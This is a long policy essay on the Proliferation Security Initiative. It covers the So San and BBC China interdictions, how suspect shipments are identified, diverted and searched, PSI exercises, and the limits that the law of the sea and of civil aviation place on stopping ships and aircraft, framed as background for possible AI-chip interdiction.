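# The Proliferation Security Initiative and the Interdiction of AI Chips

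## What the initiative is and why it was set up

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary arrangement under which states cooperate to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and the materials for making either. President George W. Bush launched it in Krakow, Poland, on 31 May 2003. Eleven states founded it, and more than a hundred have since endorsed its principles. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and endorsing it gives a state no new legal powers. Whether governments could use a similar arrangement to stop shipments of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, depends a good deal on how the PSI works and what states have achieved with it.

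### Stopping goods that have already left

Under export control, the older tool, a government lists sensitive goods and companies need a licence to send them abroad. The system depends on exporters applying for licences and on the government being willing to refuse them. It fails when a buyer hides behind a front company, and it fails completely when the exporting government is the seller. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state who ran the PSI's early diplomacy, gave this weakness as the reason for the initiative. In Arms Control Today's *Interview With John Bolton*, from November 2003, he said that a black market in weapons components was thriving despite the existing controls.

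Interdiction means stopping, delaying or seizing a shipment after it has left its place of origin. Durkalec (2012), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, describes the PSI as a last line of defence for cases where traffickers have evaded the licensing rules and loaded the goods onto a ship, plane or truck. Governments had intercepted such cargo before 2003, but in his account they lacked a common formula for doing it together.

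By this stage the goods can be hard to find and hard to recognise. Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, are harder to identify than a missile. Bolton's example was a chemical with ordinary industrial uses that is also important in plutonium reprocessing. Cargo may also change ships or aircraft at a port or airport on the way, which is known as transshipment. This can help a trafficker, but it also brings the goods within reach of customs officers. Dunne, a former head of counter-proliferation policy at the UK customs authority, reports in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2013) that most PSI interdictions happen in port.

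A ship's flag state is the state where it is registered. On the high seas that state's law governs the ship, so a foreign navy normally needs the state's consent to search it. The owner may have no other tie to the flag state. Open registries, also called flags of convenience, accept foreign owners, who use them to avoid taxes, save on wages or escape regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) reports that 35 countries had such registries and that more than 70% of commercial ships were registered outside their owner's country. A navy that wants to search a North Korean company's freighter may therefore need the consent of another country, such as Cambodia.

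### The So San

In late 2002 a freighter called the So San left North Korea with no flag and, as Recknagel (2002) reported, with its name painted over. US intelligence followed it. According to *U.S. Should Explain Libya Missile Shipment* (Drago, 2003), American officials told Madrid about its route on 5 December. They also asked the Spanish navy, which had ships in the region for the US-led campaign against terrorism, to stop it.

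The Spanish frigate Navarra did so on 9 December, in international waters in the Arabian Sea. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 short-range Scud-type ballistic missiles, conventional warheads for them, and 23 containers of nitric acid, an oxidiser for rocket engines. According to Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005), the cargo manifest listed neither the missiles nor the acid. The Spanish handed the ship to the Americans, who began escorting it towards their base at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

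Yemen then announced that the missiles were its own. In a letter of 11 December, it protested to Washington, said it had bought them for defence under old contracts, and promised not to pass them on. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that telephone calls followed between Vice President Dick Cheney and Yemen's president, and between the two countries' foreign ministers. The United States released the ship that same day, and the missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. North Korea accused the Americans of piracy and demanded compensation.

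The president's spokesman gave the official explanation in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002). He said the navies had authority to stop and search the ship, but "there is no clear authority to seize the shipment of Scud missiles". The navies could board because the ship showed no flag and appeared to have no nationality, so there was no flag state whose consent they needed. Seizing the cargo required a separate legal basis, and no rule made the cargo illegal. Treaties covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only the Missile Technology Control Regime covered missiles. It was a voluntary agreement among exporting countries, and neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to it.

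Even the search had a weaker legal basis than Fleischer suggested. Sources disagree about the ship's nationality. Ahlström says it was registered in Cambodia, while the Congressional Research Service says it was North Korean-flagged and that the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry held no ship of that name. Dunne points out that if the purpose of boarding was to establish the ship's nationality, it is hard to see why anyone needed to search the hold.

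Law was probably not the whole reason for the release, either. Yemen was an American partner against al-Qaeda, and Fleischer told reporters that missiles bound for a "rogue regime" would have been "a different matter". Washington had also waived sanctions on Yemen a few months earlier over previous purchases from North Korea, partly in return for a promise to stop buying. So the case shows a real gap in the law, and also a government with a diplomatic reason not to test how wide the gap was. (The affair had an untidy sequel. A year later, Drago reports, a Spanish defence ministry spokesman was asking Washington to explain a newspaper story, based on NATO sources, that the missiles had ended up in Libya.)

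On 10 December, while the United States held the So San, the White House published a national strategy on weapons of mass destruction that made interdiction a central part of US policy. Embarrassingly, it had to let the missiles go the next day.

### From Krakow to Paris

Bush responded less than six months later, in a speech that was mostly about repairing relations with Europe after the invasion of Iraq. In *Remarks by the President to the People of Poland*, Bush (2003) said that governments needed "the means and authority" to seize such weapons and their parts during shipment. He announced that the United States and some close allies had begun working on new agreements to search planes and ships.

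The initiative delivered less than the word "authority" suggested. Within weeks, Boese's *U.S. Pushes Initiative to Block Shipments of WMD, Missiles* found that the officials involved did not intend to create new international law. They wanted countries to use existing law more aggressively and to find out where it fell short. Boese doubted from the start that this would prevent another case like the So San.

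Ten governments joined the United States: Australia, Japan and eight European countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain). The eleven met in Madrid in June 2003 and in Brisbane in July, where they agreed to share more intelligence and hold joint exercises. At their third meeting, in Paris, they settled the text that still defines the PSI, which they published on 4 September 2003. A state endorses the PSI by publicly accepting this text.

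### What endorsing states undertake to do

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* contains four commitments, and participants will carry out all of them in ways "consistent with national legal authorities and relevant international law". A state has therefore not promised to seize a machine if its own law gives its customs officers no power to do so.

The first commitment is to interdict weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and "related materials" on their way to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". The participants involved in a case decide which countries and groups these are, based on whether they are trying to acquire such weapons or are trading in them. No outside body reviews their decision. The British government told the UK Parliament in October 2003 that there were no blacklists, but Bolton said the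 eleven had already singled out North Korea and Iran at Brisbane. When his interviewers asked about Israel, India and Pakistan, he replied that the concern was with rogue states and terrorists.

"Related materials" has no definition either. Durkalec writes that, in practice, participants take guidance from the lists kept by export-control groups and UN sanctions committees, and from catch-all clauses for unlisted items. He sees a benefit in the loose wording, since traffickers change their methods and the goods they seek. But he also thinks it exposes participants to the charge of double standards, and to the suspicion that Washington could use the PSI to make other countries enforce American export controls.

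Under the second commitment, states agree to exchange information quickly, protect each other's secrets and put "appropriate resources" into the work. The third comes closest to addressing the problem of the So San. It commits states to review their national laws, strengthen them "where necessary" and work to strengthen international law "in appropriate ways", but it sets no deadline and includes no draft of the changes.

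The fourth commitment is a list of six actions, which states will take "to the extent their national legal authorities permit".

| | What the state undertakes | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Not to transport such cargo or help to transport it, and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so | None beyond the general condition |
| (b) | To board and search ships under its own flag, in its own waters or beyond the territorial seas of other states, and seize the cargo | "reasonably suspected"; another state that asks must show "good cause" |
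| (c) | To let other states board and search its ships and seize the cargo | "seriously consider"; "under the appropriate circumstances" |
| (d) | To stop or search ships in its own waters and the zone just beyond them, to make a search a condition of entering or leaving its ports and waters, and to seize the cargo | "appropriate actions"; "reasonably suspected" |
| (e) | To make aircraft crossing its airspace land for inspection and seize the cargo, or to refuse them passage in advance | "reasonably suspected"; another state that asks must show "good cause" |
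| (f) | To inspect ships, aircraft and other transport at its transshipment points and seize the cargo | "reasonably suspected" |

The language is firmest where a state deals with its own ships, ports and airspace. It is weaker in (c), the only item under which a state would let a foreign navy board its ships, because the state agrees only to consider doing so. Nothing in the list covers boarding a foreign ship on the high seas when its flag state refuses, which the general law of the sea mostly rules out.

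### An activity, not an organization

The chairman's conclusions from the PSI's fourth meeting, held in London in October 2003, describe it as "an activity not an organisation" (Acronym Institute, *The Proliferation Security Initiative Serves Notice to WMD Traffickers*, 2003), a phrase officials have used ever since. Any government or international organisation may take part if it signs up to the Paris principles and has something useful to add. The PSI has no headquarters, no vote and no one to check whether a state keeps its word. Each state decides case by case whether to join an operation, and acts under its own law and on its own responsibility.

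The United States, the world's strongest naval power, had just discovered that it lacked legal authority, yet it set up an initiative that conferred none. Bolton argued that the authority mostly existed already. He expected most interdictions to take place on national territory, where a government's powers are strongest, and he did not want large diplomatic gatherings. "We're looking for operational capabilities," he told Arms Control Today. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a speech on the PSI's first anniversary, Bolton (2004) called its informality a fundamental reason for its success.

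The obvious alternative was a mandate from the UN Security Council. Bolton said that the Council had usually granted enforcement powers against a particular country over a particular problem, and that the eleven preferred to wait and see how events developed. The eleven included three of the Council's five permanent members. The other two, Russia and China, had expressed reservations about the PSI, and either could have vetoed a resolution. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in April 2004, suggests that the founders had judged the Council correctly. It obliges all states to control weapons-related goods, but the Congressional Research Service records that the American draft had called on states to "interdict" shipments and that the word was removed because China objected.

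The Bush administration's open preference for loose coalitions also played a part. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, the reception room of Bolton's office displayed a newspaper profile with a drawing of him cutting up treaties with scissors.

The partners had their own reasons to keep the initiative informal. At the London meeting, the United States presented a draft agreement on boarding ships, but the eleven participants did not adopt it as a binding text. Diplomats who spoke to the Arms Control Association attributed this to the PSI's flexible and informal nature. The United States then sought agreements with flag states individually. In February 2004 Liberia signed the first ship-boarding agreement, a bilateral treaty that sets out in advance how a flag state will consent to a search, and Panama signed one in May. These treaties with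 the United States gave the PSI some binding law, but only for the countries that signed them.

Keeping the PSI informal made it quick to set up. The founders had an agreed text three months after the Krakow speech, and by the London meeting more than 50 other countries had expressed support for it. The drawback is easiest to see by rerunning the So San case with the PSI in place, as Dunne does. Suppose the ship flies its Cambodian flag. The Spanish navy asks Cambodia, which has since endorsed the PSI, for permission to board, and Cambodia seriously considers the request and agrees. The sailors find the missiles, but they may keep them only if the cargo breaks Cambodian law, and endorsing the Statement did not change that law. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and 2009 provided international grounds for a seizure, but they would help the Spanish only if Cambodia had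 written them into its own law.

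## How a suspect shipment is identified, diverted and searched

In early October 2003, when the PSI was about four months old, the United States and its allies stopped a cargo of the kind Bush had described in Krakow. The BBC China, a German-owned freighter sailing from Dubai to Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed thousands of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Governments say little about most interdictions, but enough is known about this one to trace it from start to finish. The officials involved disagreed about whether the PSI had much to do with it.

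### The tip

An interdiction has to begin with intelligence about what a particular consignment contains, which ship is carrying it and roughly where that ship will be.

The centrifuge parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold enrichment technology on the black market. Libya had ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux* by RUSI, a London defence institute. Khan's associates made many of them in a factory in Malaysia. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which retells a press account, reports that the CIA had already infiltrated the factory when five containers of parts left by sea in August 2003. Satellites tracked the containers to Dubai, where the network relabelled them "used machinery" and moved them to the BBC China.

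HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, from December 2003, gives a later starting point, citing American officials who told reporters that US and British intelligence had discovered the freighter's cargo in late September. Both accounts can be true if the agencies knew about the containers before they knew about the ship.

A customs officer in Dubai had little reason to suspect used machinery, but a source inside the factory knew what it was for. Such a source is hard to get, and acting on the information puts the source at risk, because traffickers learn from a seizure that somebody has been watching. The agency that holds the intelligence therefore has to decide whether and when to act. RUSI counts the Taranto cargo as the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. It is unclear whether the agencies missed the first three or let them through to keep watching. The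 Congressional Research Service mentions reports that the agencies timed the seizure to push Libya towards disarmament.

### The request

The government with the tip rarely controls the ship, its owner and a suitable port, so it usually has to ask another government for help. The PSI's 2004 practical guidelines call for each endorsing state to name a contact point for such requests and set up an internal process for handling them. According to Durkalec, the government that receives a request judges for itself whether the information is reliable and strong enough to act on, and only the states directly involved in the case see that information.

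This can put the two governments at odds. The government sending the information wants to hide how it knows, but the one receiving it wants to find out, because it will be legally responsible for the search. If the receiver asks for more evidence and the sender hesitates, the ship keeps moving. The BBC China could travel at 16.5 knots, or nearly 400 nautical miles a day, and by the American officials' account it was less than two days from docking in Libya.

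Confusion within a government can delay a response as much as doubts about the intelligence can. A request may concern customs, the coastguard, the police, the navy and the foreign ministry, and somebody has to decide which of them acts. Some governments have a national response plan that sets out the steps and names the people who decide. Durkalec found that as late as 2012, some of the 21 endorsing states in the Operational Experts Group, whose officials plan the PSI's exercises, had no such plan.

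In the BBC China case, the request went to both the German government and the shipping company. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that the company was contacted after the German authorities learned of the cargo. A senior American official later called both "extremely cooperative".

### Why the ship goes to port

A cargo on a long route passes through several jurisdictions. Planners look for a place where a friendly government has a law that covers the goods and international law puts few limits on using it. That is usually on land or in a port, where the host state's law applies to foreign merchant ships. Foreign warships and government ships on non-commercial service are exempt even there. On the high seas, the flag state can refuse a boarding. Intercepting an aircraft in flight is harder still because there is so little time, so officials prefer to inspect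 it on the ground.

Searching a ship in port is also more practical, and would be even if the law were the same everywhere. A boarding party at sea can check the papers, talk to the crew and open what it can reach, but it cannot unload a freighter or inspect all of its cargo. A port has cranes, scanners and customs officers. So even when a navy has boarded a ship lawfully, the ship usually goes to a friendly port for a full search.

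States could act at several points along the BBC China's route. Neither Malaysia, where the parts were made, nor the United Arab Emirates, where they changed ships, was among the PSI's eleven founders. Khan's network used Dubai as its hub. Egypt controlled the Suez Canal. Germany and Italy were founders, but Germany could act only through the ship's owner, and Italy could only offer a port off the ship's route.

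The United States reportedly asked the German company that owned the BBC China to send the ship to Taranto, and the company agreed. The ship changed course shortly after leaving the canal, and a US Navy vessel escorted it in. It flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign a ship-boarding agreement with the United States until 2010. But a ship that enters a port on its owner's orders comes under the port state's law, so nobody needed Antigua and Barbuda's permission to board it at sea.

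This was quick and cheap for the governments. Most of the burden fell on the owner, who lost days and had to delay any other customers' goods on board. It also depended on the owner being an honest company that valued good relations with its own government. An owner who is part of the scheme can refuse, and a proliferating state that runs its own ships has no reason to agree. The governments then need a navy or the flag state's consent, or they must wait until the ship calls at a friendlier port.

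Durkalec reports that some governments have stayed out of the PSI partly because they fear that taking part would slow traffic through their ports.

### The "broken tail-light"

The Congressional Research Service compares the PSI's working method to police stopping a driver they suspect of carrying drugs for a broken tail-light. Officials look through all the available options for one that lets them stop the shipment, such as a fault in the ship's registration or safety certificates, or a customs declaration that does not match the cargo. The Suez Canal is so heavily regulated that the authorities can delay a ship there while they find a reason to board it.

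Governments can do this without a new treaty. It may also protect the source, since officers can cite the paperwork as their reason without mentioning the tip.

But a state with grounds to stop a ship may not have grounds to seize its cargo. Durkalec raises the case of a navy that uses a minor fault to stop a ship from a country of concern and then finds weapons materials on board. Unless a Security Council resolution covers the materials, the navy has no clear authority to seize them. It would face the same problem as in the So San case, though with better grounds for the boarding. Seizure is easier in port, provided that the host state has a law against the goods.

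At Taranto, the traffickers' centrifuge parts did not appear on the ship's manifest. Undeclared cargo gives customs officers a reason to ask questions, whatever is in the crates.

### A search can miss things, or find nothing

The officials who searched the BBC China found several thousand components, which American officials valued at tens of millions of dollars. Kerr (2005), then an analyst at the Arms Control Association, noted that the search missed some centrifuge components, which later reached Libya. An International Atomic Energy Agency report, obtained by Reuters and carried by Business Recorder, dated their delivery to March 2004. Libya declared the parts itself because it had by then renounced its weapons programmes and UN inspectors were working there, but it would have kept them if it had still wanted a nuclear weapon.

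This search took place in port, with good intelligence and no resistance from the owner. The same Reuters story traces the missed shipment to Turkey, while the intelligence agencies had been watching a factory in Malaysia, which may explain why it was missed. Searchers who know which containers they want may stop looking once they have them.

The opposite failure is to stop a ship and find nothing illegal. No PSI case of this kind is well documented, but a boarding outside the PSI shows how a government may respond. In November 2020, German forces boarded a Turkish merchant ship in the Mediterranean to enforce the UN arms embargo on Libya. *Like pirates* (German Practice in International Law, University of Bonn) quotes the Turkish government as saying that the ship had not violated the embargo, that the Germans had held it for hours in severe weather and treated its crew like criminals, and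 that the people and companies affected reserved the right to claim compensation.

Under the PSI, a shipper with such a claim would have to take it to the state that carried out the search. The Statement does not commit a government that sends a mistaken tip to share the cost. A government therefore has good reason to question a tip closely before acting on it, even when it comes from an ally.

### Seizure, return or release

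After the search, the port state decides what to do with the goods, within the limits of its own law. The operation can succeed without a seizure, and Durkalec lists several other ways to stop a shipment. For example, the exporting country can recall goods that left in breach of its licensing rules, or governments can put political pressure on a ship to return to its port of origin. Sending a cargo back avoids some questions about who may confiscate it, but the supplier still has the goods and can try another route.

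Italy kept the centrifuge parts. The ship went back to work, and ran aground off South Africa a year later.

The British government would not say what happened to the parts afterwards. Hansard (the official record of the UK Parliament) for 13 January 2004 records that an opposition politician, Michael Ancram, asked what role British officials had played, where the cargo came from and what had become of it. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, replied that Britain was an active participant in the PSI but withheld all other details. American officials had described the operation to reporters two weeks earlier.

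Governments have intelligence sources to protect, and Khan's network was still being dismantled at the time. But secrecy also lets officials choose which successes to publicise and leaves outsiders little means of checking them. Durkalec writes that even the endorsing states have no full list of interdictions, because nothing obliges them to tell one another about them.

### Whose success was it?

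American officials claimed the BBC China seizure as a PSI success as soon as the story broke. The State Department's deputy spokesman said on 31 December 2003 that the seizure showed the initiative was producing results. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth". Bolton went further, saying the seizure had been a major and perhaps decisive reason for Libya to give up its weapons programmes.

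But John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the operation, said in May 2005 that it was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier work to track and expose Khan's network. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* quotes a foreign official familiar with the operation who agreed, saying it was done "in the spirit of PSI" but was not a PSI operation.

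On 27 May Rice called the interdiction a very important success of the PSI and said, wrongly, that the cargo came from North Korea. On 31 May she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been at an early stage.

Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave the best defence of the original claim. He said it was impossible to tell whether an operation involving several PSI countries was a "PSI interdiction", and that counting such interdictions was a bizarre way to judge the initiative. In his view, the PSI exists to get governments used to working together, so when participating countries stop a shipment, the PSI has succeeded.

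This argument has some merit. Germany and Italy had sent officials to the PSI's meetings all summer, and it is easier to ask a favour of people one has already met. But the PSI can hardly fail Rademaker's test, because more than a hundred states have endorsed it and most of the world's interdictions could therefore count as its successes.

A fairer test is whether Germany and Italy would have done the same without the PSI. Boese notes that Germany had stopped such shipments in transit before the initiative existed. The source in the factory came from the pursuit of Khan, and the containers left Malaysia in August, before the PSI's founders had published their principles. Wolf's version is more convincing, although the PSI may have made the last few calls easier. The case is good evidence that governments can stop a shipment in this way, but not that they need the PSI to do it.

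Bolton's claim about Libya does not depend on who deserved credit for the seizure, which could have influenced Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, either way. The timing gives the claim some support. Secret talks had begun six months before the seizure, so it cannot have started them, but Libya had not yet set a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites. The experts were in the country within two weeks of the seizure.

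By 2012, State Department officials were describing the PSI much more modestly. They said its job was to build the capacity to interdict, and that the interdictions themselves were "beyond the scope of PSI".

### What exercises rehearse

Much of that capacity-building takes the form of exercises, and endorsing states had held 49 multinational ones by March 2012. Most were live, with real ships, aircraft or inspectors, and the rest were simulations or tabletop discussions.

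Singapore's Deep Sabre, in August 2005, was one of the large exercises. About 2,000 people from 13 countries took part, with ten ships and six patrol aircraft. The MV Avatar played a merchant ship illegally carrying dual-use chemicals. The participants had to find and track it, then asked the master to divert to port voluntarily, as the BBC China had done. He refused, so they asked the flag state for its consent, and it agreed.

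Singapore's naval divers boarded first and secured the ship. Chemical-defence specialists, the Japanese coastguard and Australian customs officers followed and made a preliminary search. When they found signs of suspicious cargo, the navies escorted the ship to Singapore for a detailed search by local authorities. Teams on shore also practised searching a container at a port scanning station.

The scenario covers most of the chain, but it assumes that the flag state consents, and this is where a real operation is most likely to stall. It also relies heavily on military forces to stop a merchant ship. Durkalec reports that some members of the Operational Experts Group have criticised PSI exercises in general for this military emphasis. Most real cases involve commercial trade in dual-use goods and are handled by customs or port officials. Cases that require armed force are extremely rare.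 He also found that in the years before 2012, organisers had tended to add a PSI scenario to a regional military exercise that was already scheduled.

Some exercises cover less visible problems, such as a government refusing to share information with some of its partners, or what customs officers and prosecutors should do once the goods are ashore. Participants often say that the main benefit is meeting people, including those from other agencies of their own government. That is plausible, since requests between ministries can be badly delayed, but the benefit is hard to measure.

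More recent exercises in the Asia-Pacific give civilian agencies a larger role. Japan hosted Pacific Shield 25 in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025, with experts from 26 countries. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *APER Joint Statement* (2025), Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces trained off the Boso Peninsula, while Japan's coastguard, customs service, police and foreign ministry ran a separate exercise in Tokyo Bay. Pacific Shield 25 also included a tabletop exercise, held amid newer concerns such as cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", in which know-how or designs change hands without any cargo for customs to inspect.

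New Zealand's foreign ministry led the next exercise in the series, Maru, in Auckland in November 2026. According to *Keeping our ports secure* (2026), from the maritime regulator Maritime NZ, Customs leads on cargo and the border, the defence force provides military capability, and the port follows a security plan that the regulator has already approved.

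## Where international law allows a ship or aircraft to be stopped

New Zealand's customs officers can open a container on the Auckland waterfront because New Zealand law applies there. Twenty miles out to sea they have much less power over a foreign ship, and beyond that they have almost none. The limits come mainly from two treaties that predate the PSI. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) covers ships, and the Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, covers aircraft.

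The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, but it accepts the relevant rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. These rules apply in peacetime, and a state at war has further powers over other countries' shipping, such as blockade.

### In port and close to shore

In ports and other internal waters, such as harbours and river mouths, officials' powers over a foreign merchant ship and its cargo depend on the host state's own law, as they did at Taranto. Durkalec found that some endorsing states lacked the laws they needed. If a port state makes a search a condition of entry, Article 25 of the convention allows it to enforce that condition while the ship is still approaching.

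The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign there, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage. They may sail through without permission as long as they keep moving and do nothing "prejudicial to the peace, good order or security of the coastal State". Lawyers disagree about whether the passage of a freighter carrying missile parts to a third country is innocent. The argument for stopping it is that "security" is a broad word. Durkalec reports that some experts consider an illegitimate transfer of weapons materials enough to make the passage non-innocent, and that a state that criminalizes such transit may have a further reason to board.

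The wording of the convention mostly favours the ship. Article 19 lists activities that make a passage harmful, such as weapons practice, spying, and unloading goods in breach of customs law. These are all things a ship does during its passage, and the list does not include merely carrying a cargo. Article 23 implies that ships carrying nuclear substances also have the right of passage, and requires only that they carry the right documents and take precautions. Article 24 forbids the coastal state to discriminate against ships "carrying cargoes to, from or on behalf of any State", which is a problem for a government that wants to stop only ships bound for North Korea.

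Criminal law also gives a coastal state little basis for stopping a passing ship. Under Article 27, the state should not make arrests or investigate on board over a crime committed during the passage, except in four cases: the crime affects the coastal state, it disturbs the country's peace, the captain or the flag state's consul asks for help, or the police are suppressing the drug trade. Narcotics are the only cargo the article singles out. A government could argue that a nuclear warhead falls under one of the first two exceptions, but this would be harder to argue for machine tools bound for another country. The coastal state does keep its powers of arrest over a ship that has just left one of its ports and is crossing the territorial sea.

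A strait is an easy place for a navy to wait for a ship, but stopping one there is even harder to justify legally. In a strait that connects two stretches of open sea, such as Gibraltar or Malacca, ships and aircraft have a right of transit passage, which the bordering states may not hamper or suspend. Those states can apply their customs laws only to goods that a ship loads or unloads on the way.

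A state may claim a contiguous zone between 12 and 24 nautical miles from its coast. There it can act only to prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws committed on its territory or in its territorial sea. Officials could stop a ship heading for one of their ports with undeclared goods. Durkalec considers the justification for stopping a ship that is only passing by "highly problematic".

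The PSI's Statement nevertheless commits states to stop or search any ship in the contiguous zone that they reasonably suspect of carrying proliferation-related cargo, though its general requirement to act consistently with international law presumably limits this commitment. Yoo and Sulmasy (2006), who support the initiative, are less careful in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, where they write that states may board foreign ships in both the territorial sea and the contiguous zone. They mention the contiguous zone's purpose, but not that a ship on its way elsewhere may have broken none of the laws that the coastal state can enforce there.

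*High Seas*, the part of the United Nations convention that covers the open ocean, includes a right of hot pursuit against foreign ships that break a coastal state's laws. A warship or other government vessel may chase such a ship out of the coastal zones into open water if it first gives a signal to stop that the ship can see or hear, and if it never breaks off the chase. The right ends when the ship enters the territorial sea of its own country or a third country.

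### On the high seas

For a navy looking for weapons, the high seas in effect begin where the contiguous zone ends. Many coastal states have an exclusive economic zone that extends to 200 nautical miles, but their rights there mostly concern fish, oil and other resources, and foreign ships keep their freedom of navigation.

Only the flag state has authority over a ship on the high seas, apart from exceptions in treaties. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's permission if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or, in some circumstances, unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it is concealing that it has the same nationality as the warship. Carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is not one of these grounds.

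The most important ground for the PSI is statelessness, as in the So San case. A ship may be stateless because no country has registered it. Article 92 also allows other states to treat a ship as stateless if it sails under two flags and switches between them when convenient.

Even then, the warship must start by sending a boat under an officer to check the ship's documents. The boarding party may examine the ship further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify it, the ship has a right to compensation for any loss. These rules give little legal basis for a cargo search, as Dunne pointed out about the So San.

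The "broken tail-light" method works badly this far from shore. Under Article 94, a state that thinks another country's ship is badly run can only report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. A flag state that is itself a country of proliferation concern is unlikely to investigate vigorously.

Warships, and other government ships on purely non-commercial service, are immune on the high seas as well as in port. A government can therefore protect a shipment by putting it on a naval vessel, if it has one that can make the voyage. A state-owned freighter carrying goods for paying customers is not immune. It is less clear whether immunity covers a freighter that a government owns and uses only to move its own weapons, because the convention does not define "non-commercial".

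### Boarding and seizing

The right to board a ship does not include the right to take its cargo, as the So San showed, and the convention deals with the two separately. Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship and the property on board, and Article 109 allows certain states to seize an illegal broadcaster's equipment. For a stateless ship, the convention gives only a right to visit. If a ship has a flag state, that state can agree to a seizure as well as a search.

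### In the air

A state has complete sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial sea. Aircraft, unlike ships, have no right of innocent passage there, so on paper a government has more power over a foreign cargo plane than over a foreign freighter in its territorial sea. Scheduled flights need the government's permission, which can carry conditions such as a ban on weapons-related cargo. Charter and other unscheduled flights may cross without prior permission, but the government may require them to land. Article 16 of the Chicago Convention allows officials to search a plane once it is on the ground.

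The convention also has a rule about cargo, which the law of the sea lacks. Under Article 35, no aircraft on an international flight may carry "munitions of war or implements of war" over a state without that state's permission, and each state decides by regulation what counts as either. A state may also ban other goods for reasons of public order and safety, provided it applies the same ban to its own aircraft on international flights. A government could therefore give itself legal grounds to act against a plane carrying centrifuge parts by restricting them in its own regulations.

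Making the plane land is the difficult part. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which took effect in 1998 for the states that had ratified it, lets a state order a civil aircraft to land if it has reasonable grounds to conclude that the aircraft is being used for a purpose "inconsistent with the aims of this Convention". The pilot must obey, but the article also forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and an interception must not endanger the people on board. If the pilot ignores the order, fighter jets can do little more than follow the plane and signal to it until it leaves the country's airspace.

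National law can be stricter than international law. Germany passed a law in 2004 that allowed its air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner as a last resort. *The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Tentative Assessment*, a chapter in a collection on nuclear non-proliferation law, records that Germany's Constitutional Court struck the law down in February 2006. Since the court did not allow this against hijackers, it would be very unlikely to allow it against smugglers.

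State aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service, need permission to enter another country's airspace. A government that suspects the cargo can refuse entry, but any state aircraft it lets in is immune from search. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Pakistani C-130 military transport plane that reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea in the summer of 2002. No PSI state could lawfully have intercepted it.

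In international airspace, only the state where an aircraft is registered has jurisdiction over it. Durkalec notes that action against a foreign aircraft there without that state's consent would be both illegal and impractical. The right to visit a stateless ship has no useful equivalent for aircraft, because officials cannot board a plane in flight to check its papers. A trafficker who can afford air freight is safest using a long-range plane on a route that avoids unfriendly countries.

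### Permission in advance

The United States has signed 11 ship-boarding agreements. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands signed in 2004; Croatia, Cyprus and Belize in 2005; Malta and Mongolia in 2007; the Bahamas in 2008; and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010.

When American officials ask to board a ship, the flag state typically has two hours to refuse, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the agreement with Liberia, for example, failing to reply in time counts as consent. This rule matters because a small registry may have nobody on duty at night, and a ship as fast as the BBC China covers 33 nautical miles in two hours.

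Washington chose its eleven partners well. By Durkalec's figures, four of them, Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas, had about 45% of the world's merchant tonnage around 2010. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 study of ships under flags of convenience that carried arms, dual-use goods or narcotics in reported trafficking cases. The five most common flags were Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras, and only Honduras has no agreement. However, an owner who knows about the agreements can register the ship in a country without one, though not during a voyage unless the ship really changes hands or registry.

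The agreements also only partly close the old gap, because they may allow a boarding but not necessarily a seizure. Yoo and Sulmasy are more optimistic and argue that the flag state's consent would cover many seizures too. That depends on what the flag state has agreed to, since a government might let the US Coast Guard inspect a container but still want to decide for itself what happens to the contents.

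Other countries can get something similar through a multilateral treaty. The 1988 Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Against the Safety of Maritime Navigation (SUA Convention) covered hijackings and other attacks on ships but had no rules about cargo. A 2005 protocol requires its parties to make it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by sea. For dual-use equipment, the prosecutor must show that the person transporting it intended it for such a weapon, which would be hard to prove against the captain of a container ship.

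Boarding a ship under the protocol still requires the flag state's consent. A party may choose to declare in advance that others can board its ships if it fails to answer a request within four hours. The protocol also exempts certain nuclear shipments to and from members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which never joined that treaty, objected to the exemption as discriminatory.

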